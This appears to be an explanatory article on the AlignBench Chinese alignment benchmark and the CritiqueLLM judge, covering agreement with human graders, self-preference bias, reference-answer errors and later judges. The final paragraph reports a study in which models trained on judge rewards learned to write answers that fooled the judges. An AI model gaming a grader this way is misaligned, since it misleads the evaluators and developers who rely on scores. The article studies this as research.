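Among the 17 models tested in 2023, the two versions of GPT-4 led clearly. ChatGLM-Turbo (6.24), ERNIE Bot (6.14) and GPT-3.5 (6.08) followed, with scores too close for their order to mean much without error bars. Qwen-14B-Chat was the best of the downloadable models at 5.72, and a Chinese adaptation of Meta's LLaMA-2 came last at 3.35. Chinese developers' models lagged mainly in reasoning, where the best of them scored 5.15. In advanced Chinese, which covers characters, idioms, culture and history, ERNIE Bot beat GPT-4 Turbo 7.60 to 7.33.

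### Do people agree with the judge?

Liu and colleagues sampled 400 questions and collected answers from eight models, ranging from GPT-4 to a weak 7-billion-parameter adaptation of LLaMA-2. Human annotators, who could see the reference answers, rated the 3,200 answers from 1 to 5. GPT-4 then graded the same answers with three prompts. The general prompt was a lightly modified translation of the one from MT-Bench, an English test with 80 questions. The second prompt added the score bands, and the full AlignBench prompt added both the score bands and the dimensions.

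| Agreement with people | General prompt | With score bands | Full AlignBench prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-level correlation | 0.618 | 0.628 | 0.638 |
| Pairwise agreement, without ties | 0.751 | 0.724 | 0.753 |
| System-level correlation | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

The full prompt has only a tiny advantage over the general one. When people rated one answer above another, GPT-4 put the two in the opposite order about a quarter of the time with either prompt. The gain in text-level correlation was largest in advanced Chinese, from 0.576 to 0.634, while the general prompt did slightly better in writing. However, correlation doesn't capture how the bands help correct inflated scores, because a judge that gives every answer two points too many can still correlate perfectly with people's ratings.

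The near-perfect system-level correlation is weak evidence that AlignBench can separate two models as close as ChatGLM-Turbo and ERNIE Bot. The eight models differed so much in quality that almost any sensible judge would have ranked them correctly, and the general prompt scored 0.998 too. The annotators also used the same reference answers as GPT-4, so a mistake in a reference could have misled both and made them agree more.

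There is clearer evidence that the prompt improved the explanations. In a separate study with 500 answers, annotators compared critiques for soundness, readability and consistency with the score. Excluding ties, they preferred the full prompt's critiques to the general prompt's 58.3% of the time, and to those from the prompt with only the bands 63.4% of the time. Length may explain part of this preference. The guidelines treated detail as a strength, and the AlignBench prompt requires a comment on every dimension, whereas the general prompt asks for a brief explanation.

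AlignBench's agreement figure of 0.998 dates from 2023, and high agreement has probably become harder to achieve since then. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) compared how several alignment tests ranked 23 models with the rankings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. All the tests matched the human votes less closely than their developers had first reported, probably because models had become stronger and harder to tell apart.

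### When the reference answer is wrong or too short

Liu and colleagues also publish two mistakes by GPT-4, the judge. In one, the question was which country bordering China has the highest GDP, and the reference answer was Japan, which has no land border with China. A model correctly answered India, but GPT-4 marked this as a factual error. GPT-4 also answered India when the researchers asked it the question directly, so its grading mistake came from following the reference answer.

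In the other case, the question was when the modern Olympic Games began, and the reference answer was "1896". A model gave the right year but added that more than thirty countries had taken part, when the real number was 13. GPT-4 praised the extra background and scored the answer 9, so the invented detail raised the score above the 8 that a plain "1896" would get.

Checking references against sources would fix the first mistake. The second could occur even with an accurate reference, because the judge has nothing to check claims against if the reference doesn't cover them. Liu and colleagues suggest adding a separate fact-checking tool. References are still useful on balance. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) tested 11 openly available models as judges on five datasets and found that good use of references made judging more accurate, especially for models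 with 9 billion parameters or fewer.

Version 1.1, in use by June 2024, addressed the first problem. According to *ChatGLM*, it improved the reference answers, mainly by adding the web evidence for knowledge questions. SourcePulse's *AlignBench by THUDM*, a summary of the code repository, also mentions manual corrections. Almost all models scored slightly lower on the new version. GPT-4 fell from 7.53 to 7.46 and GPT-4 Turbo from 8.01 to 7.90. The newest GLM-4 tied with the newest GPT-4 Turbo at 8.00, although Zhipu describes its own model as ahead.

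### One model, several scores

Besides Qwen and DeepSeek, Liu and colleagues list Yi, Baichuan and Abab among the models whose developers had adopted the test by the time the final paper appeared. *YuLan* (2024) also used it, alongside the English test AlpacaEval, and found that models' abilities in the two languages differed considerably, which is a good argument for having a Chinese test.

Many of these users replaced the original judge, so their scores can't be compared. *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024), on a model from the Chinese company 01.AI, used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and scored Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B at 7.51. *COIG-P* (2025), which presents a large Chinese preference dataset, used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and gave the same model 6.80. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives it 7.89, and the tracker LLM Stats lists a self-reported score equivalent to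 8.16.

The judge is an obvious cause of this spread, though different versions of the questions or different settings for generating answers may also contribute. The prompt fixes only one point on the scale. A reference-quality answer should get about 8 from any judge, but the penalty for a missing step or a dull paragraph depends on how strict the judge is. Adding a constant would not correct for this, because the gap between judges is not the same size each time. ChatGLM3-6B scored 4.97 with GPT-4 as judge in 2023 and 3.46 in COIG-P, a drop of 1.51, while Qwen2.5-72B's scores with the two versions of GPT-4o differ by 0.71.

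Rankings may be more reliable than scores. *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* and *COIG-P* both rank GPT-4o above Qwen2.5-72B, and Qwen2.5-72B above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though both used a version of GPT-4o as the judge. A 0.38-point rise like ChatGLM's is therefore meaningful only when the same judge grades both models on the same version of the test.

### Is AlignBench still useful?

For strong models, AlignBench had little left to measure by 2025. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives these scores on version 1.1:

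| Reasoning models | Score | Models answering without extended reasoning | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.03 | Qwen3-235B | 8.91 |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.94 | DeepSeek-V3 | 8.64 |
| OpenAI o1 | 8.86 | GPT-4o | 8.42 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.76 | Llama 4 Maverick | 7.97 |
| | | Qwen2.5-72B | 7.89 |

The four reasoning models score within 0.27 points of each other. Qwen3 appears in both columns because it can answer with or without reasoning at length first. Reasoning raised its score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from 24.7% to 81.5%, but raised its AlignBench score by only 0.03, even though mathematics and logic make up half the total.

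An average near 9 also means the judge rated typical answers much better than the references, which GPT-4 drafted in 2023. At that level, the references give little guidance on what a better answer would look like. The leading models of late 2026 are far stronger than those in the table, so new scores would probably be even less useful to their developers.

Researchers also use AlignBench to compare training data for small models, which still have room to improve. *TaP* (2025) used it, with GPT-4o as judge, to compare datasets for supervised fine-tuning. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 3.98 after training on one existing Chinese dataset and 4.41 after training on another.

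COIG-P used AlignBench as its main test and reported gains of 2% to 12% from training on its roughly one million preference pairs, while most older Chinese datasets made models worse. However, GPT-4o judged the test and was also one of eight models that scored answers for the training data, so the trained models may partly have learned to produce answers that GPT-4o rates highly.

Activity around the original AlignBench has slowed. SourcePulse's April 2026 summary shows no new issues or proposed code changes in the preceding month, and in June 2026 LLM Stats listed results for only four models, with Qwen2.5-72B from 2024 at the top. DeepSeek was an early adopter, but the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) bases its discussion of Chinese on C-Eval, which is a multiple-choice exam, and a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns. The report's table of open-ended conversation results covers English.

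No single test has replaced AlignBench. Alibaba reported AlignBench scores alongside results from two writing tests and Arena-Hard, a set of difficult general questions. Researchers from Zhipu and Tsinghua extended the approach to images with AlignMMBench, which has 1,054 images and 4,978 question-answer pairs, some in multi-turn conversations. AlignMMBench also tests whether a model's answers stay stable when a question is reworded, which AlignBench did not test. Its judge is a fine-tuned version of ChatGLM3-6B, which the researchers found more consistent with human graders than GPT-4 was.

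Newer Chinese tests tend to be narrower. The COIG-P team built CRBench to test reward models rather than chatbots. *ABench* (2026) examines models' values under adversarial conditions, which AlignBench could not do because it banned sensitive questions. *CNeo-Bench* (2026) tests 18 models on newly coined Chinese words. It checks answers by exact match where possible. For definitions, a Qwen3 model compares the answer with a reference and marks it right or wrong. This avoids the choice between close scores such as 6 and 7, though the judge can still make mistakes.

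## Can CritiqueLLM replace GPT-4 as a judge?

AlignBench uses GPT-4 to grade answers, so anyone who runs the test has to pay for every grade and send the answers to OpenAI. OpenAI can also change or withdraw the judge at any time. Ke and colleagues trained CritiqueLLM as a substitute that researchers could control. In December 2023, the AlignBench website began using it to grade submissions, which took about five minutes per model.

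The name CritiqueLLM refers to two systems. In November 2023, Ke and colleagues described models with 6, 12 and 66 billion parameters that graded one answer at a time. In 2024 they published a largely rewritten paper about a new 6B model that could also compare two answers and was trained on data from a method called Eval-Instruct. The strongest claims for CritiqueLLM come from 2023 and concern the 66B model, so they are weak evidence about the 6B model that other researchers later tested.

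### The 2023 version

Ke and colleagues started with 706 user questions, had ChatGPT write about 260,000 more, and filtered these down to 1,000 varied ones. Ten chatbots answered them and GPT-4 graded the answers. When GPT-4 graded without a reference answer, most of its scores were near the top or bottom of the scale, which made them poor training data.

The solution was to prompt GPT-4 twice in one conversation. GPT-4 first graded each answer against a reference, using detailed criteria. It then rewrote the critique to remove any mention of the reference, and could change the score by at most one point. Ke and colleagues fine-tuned ChatGLM2 models on 8,865 graded answers. They trained separate judges for grading with and without references, because mixing the two kinds of data made the models worse at both.

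They tested the judges on 2,000 AlignBench answers that people had graded, from eight models answering 250 questions each:

| Judge | Text-level, with references | Text-level, without | System-level, with references | System-level, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM2-6B, no judge training | 0.194 | 0.178 | 0.705 | 0.577 |
| ChatGPT | 0.392 | 0.219 | 0.909 | 0.724 |
| CritiqueLLM-6B | 0.434 | 0.240 | 0.936 | 0.797 |
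| CritiqueLLM-12B | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.950 | 0.909 |
| CritiqueLLM-66B | 0.591 | 0.428 | 0.989 | 0.967 |
| GPT-4 | 0.629 | 0.503 | 0.995 | 0.987 |

Training worked, and larger judges were better. Ke and colleagues concluded that an even larger model might become a reliable alternative to GPT-4. That's plausible, but the returns were already shrinking. With references, going from 6B to 12B added 0.078 to the text-level correlation, while adding another 0.079 took a model more than five times the size of the 12B. More data of the same kind probably wouldn't have helped much either, since the 6B model stopped improving after about 60% of the training data and the 12B model after about 80%.

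Without references, the 66B model beat GPT-4 in three of the eight categories, most clearly in advanced Chinese (0.486 against 0.416). It could do so despite being trained on GPT-4's critiques because GPT-4 had references when it wrote them but not when it took the test. CritiqueLLM remained behind in mathematics, which Ke and colleagues attribute to ChatGLM being weaker at mathematics than GPT-4.

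### Does it recover 95% of GPT-4's ability?

In the first AlignBench abstract, Liu and colleagues wrote that CritiqueLLM "recovers 95% of GPT-4's evaluation ability", without saying how they measured it. The closest match is the text-level correlation when references are provided, where CritiqueLLM's 0.591 is 94% of GPT-4's 0.629. Without references, the ratio is 85%. At system level, it is 98% or 99%.

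A ratio of correlations is a poor measure of ability. By this measure, ChatGPT recovers 91% of GPT-4's system-level ability with references, even though it agrees with people about individual answers far less often than GPT-4 does. As with AlignBench's own system-level figure, the test is easy because the eight models being ranked differ so much. They form 28 pairs, and the rank correlations imply that ChatGPT ordered 25 of them as people did. The 66B CritiqueLLM matched people on all 28 pairs with references and on 27 without.

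The abstract of the final AlignBench paper, from August 2024, leaves the 95% claim out, though the code repository's README file kept it.

### Eval-Instruct

The 2024 version needed training data for four tasks: grading one answer or comparing two, each with or without a reference. Grading one answer with a reference is the easiest for GPT-4, so Eval-Instruct starts there and has GPT-4 convert the resulting critiques into the other three kinds.

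Comparing two answers without a reference is two conversions away from the starting point, and GPT-4 can make them in either order. Suppose a user asks how many minutes a train journey takes if it leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 11:15. The reference answer is 95. Answer A gives 95 with brief working, and answer B gives 85 in a friendlier tone with some travel tips. GPT-4 scores A at 8 and B at 3. The two routes then look like this:

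| | Compare first | Remove the reference first |
|---|---|---|
| First conversion | GPT-4 compares the answers: A matches the reference and B is ten minutes short, so A wins. | GPT-4 rewrites each critique: A is correct and keeps its 8. B should have found 95 minutes and keeps its 3. |
| Second conversion | GPT-4 rewrites the comparison without mentioning the reference. A still wins. | GPT-4 compares the answers with the help of the rewritten critiques. A wins. |

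Both routes rank A higher, so the example stays in the training data. If both answers had been correct and scored 8 and 7, one route might have ranked A higher for being brief and the other B for being helpful. This could happen because GPT-4 may overrule a small difference in scores if it explains why, although a large difference should normally settle the comparison. Ke and colleagues removed the 7.7% of cases in which the two routes disagreed.

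This check catches unstable judgements but not errors in the original critique. If the reference had wrongly given 85 minutes, GPT-4 would probably have marked A down at the start, and both routes could then have ranked B higher.

Removing the references also creates a subtler problem. The instructions let GPT-4 use facts from the reference as long as readers can't tell that it exists. A judge trained on such critiques is therefore given confident corrections ("the journey takes 95 minutes") without their source. When it later grades without a reference, it has to work out the right answer itself, and it may be better at sounding confident than at doing the arithmetic.

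### What the 2024 version could do

With reference answers, the new 6B model reached a text-level correlation of 0.555, which is 88% of GPT-4's 0.629. Without them, which is the harder setting, it reached 0.366, or 70% of GPT-4's 0.523.

It was still a big improvement on the 6B model of 2023, and with references it also beat the old 12B model. Better training data is the likely reason. The comparison isn't exact, though, because GPT-4's result without references rose from 0.503 to 0.523 between the two papers, so something about the test had changed.

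When Ke and colleagues trained the model on verdicts alone, without explanations, its agreement with people in pairwise comparisons fell from 70.56% to 60.19%. Writing an explanation first lets the model work through the answers before giving a verdict. It also gives the model much more to learn from in each training example than a single verdict would.

One of Ke and colleagues' examples shows what a good critique adds. A user asks for a paragraph expressing loneliness, based on a line of classical verse about withered vines, old trees and crows at dusk. The chatbot's paragraph ends by saying that solitude has taught the narrator strength. People gave it 3 out of 5. GPT-4 gave it 9 out of 10 and found no clear shortcomings, while CritiqueLLM gave it 7 and pointed out that the hopeful ending weakens the mood the user wanted. Ke and colleagues picked this example, so it shows the model at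 its best.

### Do its critiques improve answers?

A critique that correctly identifies an answer's flaws should help a model fix them. To test this, Ke and colleagues had a judge criticise ChatGPT's answers without seeing reference answers, told ChatGPT to revise its answers using the critiques, and had GPT-4 grade the original and revised versions.

With the 2024 model's critiques, the average rose from 6.385 to 6.530. It fell in logic, mathematics and advanced Chinese. The 2023 test of the 66B model had produced a similar pattern, and it also included other critics:

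| Source of critiques | Overall | Open questions | Mathematics | Logical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original answers) | 6.368 | 7.038 | 6.057 | 5.345 |
| ChatGPT | 6.264 | 6.923 | 5.486 | 5.138 |
| GPT-4 | 6.448 | 7.154 | 6.143 | 4.345 |
| CritiqueLLM-66B | 6.532 | 7.615 | 5.971 | 4.483 |

ChatGPT's answers got worse when it revised them using its own criticism, so a second attempt alone does not explain the gain from CritiqueLLM's criticism. But GPT-4 graded the revisions, and CritiqueLLM was trained on criticism from GPT-4, so some of the gain may come from advice that leads to the kind of answers GPT-4 scores highly.

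Ke and colleagues examined the reasoning failures and found that CritiqueLLM had sometimes misjudged the steps of an argument. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4's critiques lowered the logic score even further. ChatGPT may also have given up correct answers too easily when a critic objected. The sample was also small. It probably had only 29 questions, since every logic score in the table is a multiple of 1/29.

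### Does each judge favour its own family?

A company that trains both a chatbot and a judge has a problem if the judge favors the chatbot's answers. This self-preference bias can arise unintentionally, because the judge may give higher scores to phrasing and structure typical of its own model family.

Liu and colleagues published two AlignBench rankings of the same 17 models in the README, one with GPT-4 as judge and one with CritiqueLLM. They do not give the size of the CritiqueLLM model, but the ranking dates from 2023. Switching the judge from GPT-4 to CritiqueLLM changes the average scores as follows:

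| Developer of the graded models | Overall | Reasoning | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu (four ChatGLM models) | +0.04 | −0.10 | +0.17 |
| Others (ten models) | −0.16 | −0.17 | −0.15 |
| OpenAI (three models) | −0.51 | −0.73 | −0.29 |

The ranking of the 17 models hardly changes when CritiqueLLM replaces GPT-4 as the judge. One of the few swaps is between ChatGLM-Pro and GPT-3.5. ChatGLM-Pro trails by 0.25 points when GPT-4 is the judge but leads 5.73 to 5.68 when CritiqueLLM is. The shift toward ChatGLM models is larger in the language categories, where ChatGLM-Turbo goes from just behind GPT-4 to 0.47 points ahead of it.

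This is consistent with self-preference, but the two rankings cannot show which judge is biased. CritiqueLLM may overrate ChatGLM, GPT-4 may overrate OpenAI's models, or both may be true.

The drop for OpenAI's models could also be due to weaker reasoning by the judge rather than preference. Most of the drop comes from mathematics and logic, where these models were strongest. A judge that is weaker at reasoning may fail to recognise some correct solutions, and this would lower the scores of the best reasoners most. This explains the language results less well, and it doesn't fit the models in the middle of the ranking. GPT-4 had scored ChatGLM-Turbo, ERNIE Bot and GPT-3.5 almost equally. With CritiqueLLM, ChatGLM-Turbo gains 0.12, while ERNIE Bot loses 0.23 and GPT-3.5 loses 0.40. Some family preference is therefore likely, although the comparison includes only one model from each developer.

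Telling which judge is off requires human grades, which Ke and colleagues supplied in 2023. Human graders scored GPT-4's answers 1.77 points above the average of three ChatGLM models. The gap was 2.14 points with GPT-4 as judge and 1.54 with the 66B CritiqueLLM. Each judge therefore differed from the human graders in the direction that favoured its own model family. GPT-4 differed slightly more, but this means little because the size of the human gap depends on how the researchers converted five-point grades to a ten-point scale.

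The gap in CritiqueLLM's scores was much narrower for the smaller judges, at 0.84 points for the 6B model and 1.09 for the 12B. Ke and colleagues interpret this as a bias that decreases as the judge gets larger. It could equally mean that small judges are worse at telling good answers from mediocre ones, which would bring all models' scores closer together.

Ke and colleagues acknowledge the bias and say that nobody has a satisfactory solution. They advise using several judges built on different base models. Liu and colleagues had in effect done this by publishing both rankings, and they warned that each judge was known to have some bias towards itself.

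### How it compares with later judges

Researchers at Tianjin University tested the 6B CritiqueLLM independently. Leng, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Praetor*, compared it with their own 7B judge and with general models that had no special training as judges. In pairwise tests they showed each pair in both orders, and counted a judge as right only if it chose the correct answer both times:

| Judge | AlignBench pairs | JudgeBench | Average of six tests |
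|---|---|---|---|
| CritiqueLLM-6B | 58.3% | 13.6% | 48.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no judge training | 66.9% | 25.6% | 50.9% |
| CompassJudger-1-7B | 76.4% | 49.2% | 64.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77.6% | 48.6% | 65.1% |
| Praetor-7B | 77.7% | 49.1% | 65.7% |

JudgeBench consists of difficult English questions, so it was an unfair test for a judge trained mainly on Chinese. The AlignBench result is stronger evidence against CritiqueLLM, because that benchmark is in Chinese and comes from the same research group, yet an ordinary chat model of about the same size beat it. Leng and colleagues had an interest in their own judge winning, but not in how CritiqueLLM ranked against the chat model. CritiqueLLM did better at grading single answers. Its correlation on AlignBench was 0.61, about the same as Qwen2.5-7B's 0.62 and higher than CompassJudger-1's 0.57. However, it could only grade on a ten-point scale,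 even when the test used a five-point one.

This rigidity was common among early trained judges. In *CompassJudger-1*, Cao, Lam and colleagues (2024) found that many specialised judges could not follow a new grading format, though they did not test CritiqueLLM, which they name as a forerunner. One judge, asked for an explanation and a verdict on a five-step scale, replied with a single letter. To avoid this, Cao and colleagues included general chat data in the roughly 900,000 examples used to train their own judge.

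The CompassJudger-1 paper also reports that its judge has over 95% of GPT-4o's judging ability, a figure with much the same weakness as the earlier 95%. It is a correlation between average scores for ten models, and it treats GPT-4o's verdicts as correct. On individual questions, the best CompassJudger-1 model agreed with GPT-4o 72% of the time. The paper's comparison with human votes is more informative. On Chinese conversations, the 32B judge agreed with people 61.2% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 60.8% of the time. In English, GPT-4o led by 66.4% to 61.4%.

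*AlignMMBench* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes CritiqueVLM, a judge for questions about images that Zhipu and Tsinghua trained on scores and explanations from human annotators instead of GPT-4. On answers from a model that was not in the training data, its scores had a correlation of 0.778 with people's, barely above GPT-4's 0.770. Its average error was clearly smaller, at 1.15 points compared with 1.49. Training on human data seems to have helped it match how strictly people score more than which answers they prefer. CritiqueVLM does not take images as input, so it depends entirely on the reference answers.

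Researchers disagree about whether specially trained judges are still worth having. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) found that fine-tuned judges excelled on tests resembling their training data but could not replace GPT-4 in general. *JudgePanel* (2026) likewise reports that specialised judges do not consistently beat general models and that most are swayed by the order of the answers, though its own compact judge beat all the models it was compared with. In *FairJudge* (2026), trained judges with 2 to 8 billion parameters did well against far larger general models, whose results varied from test to test. Both favourable results come from developers testing their own judges.

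Cheap general models have weakened the financial case for training a specialized judge. *RankJudge* (2026) rated general models on how well they judged multi-turn conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat GPT-5.5, but the freely downloadable Gemma 4 31B did respectably and cost about a fifth of a cent per comparison, less than a tenth of Gemini's price. Claude Opus 4.7 did worse than both Gemini and Gemma, so a model that writes well is not necessarily a good judge.

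Small trained judges may still be useful in reinforcement learning, which needs a huge number of grades. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared an 8B model that writes out its judgements with a small trained scorer built on a 1.7B model. The GPT-4o labels for the scorer cost about $2.43, and it used less than a tenth of the judging time. The model trained on its rewards scored 0.643 on a science test, against 0.594 for the model trained with the 8B judge. GPT-4o also graded that test, so part of the advantage may come from the scorer having learned GPT-4o's grading tendencies.

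Using a judge for training adds another problem, because the model being trained learns to exploit the judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) treated a strong judge's verdicts as correct and trained weaker judges to imitate it. Judges that reasoned before deciding produced much better models than those that didn't, provided the judges had learned from the strong judge's reasoning as well as its verdicts. This fits the finding that CritiqueLLM is less accurate without explanations. But the models earned their high scores by learning to write answers that fooled the judges, and the same tricks worked on Arena-Hard. Using several judges, as Ke and colleagues advise, protects against this only if the same trick doesn't fool them all.
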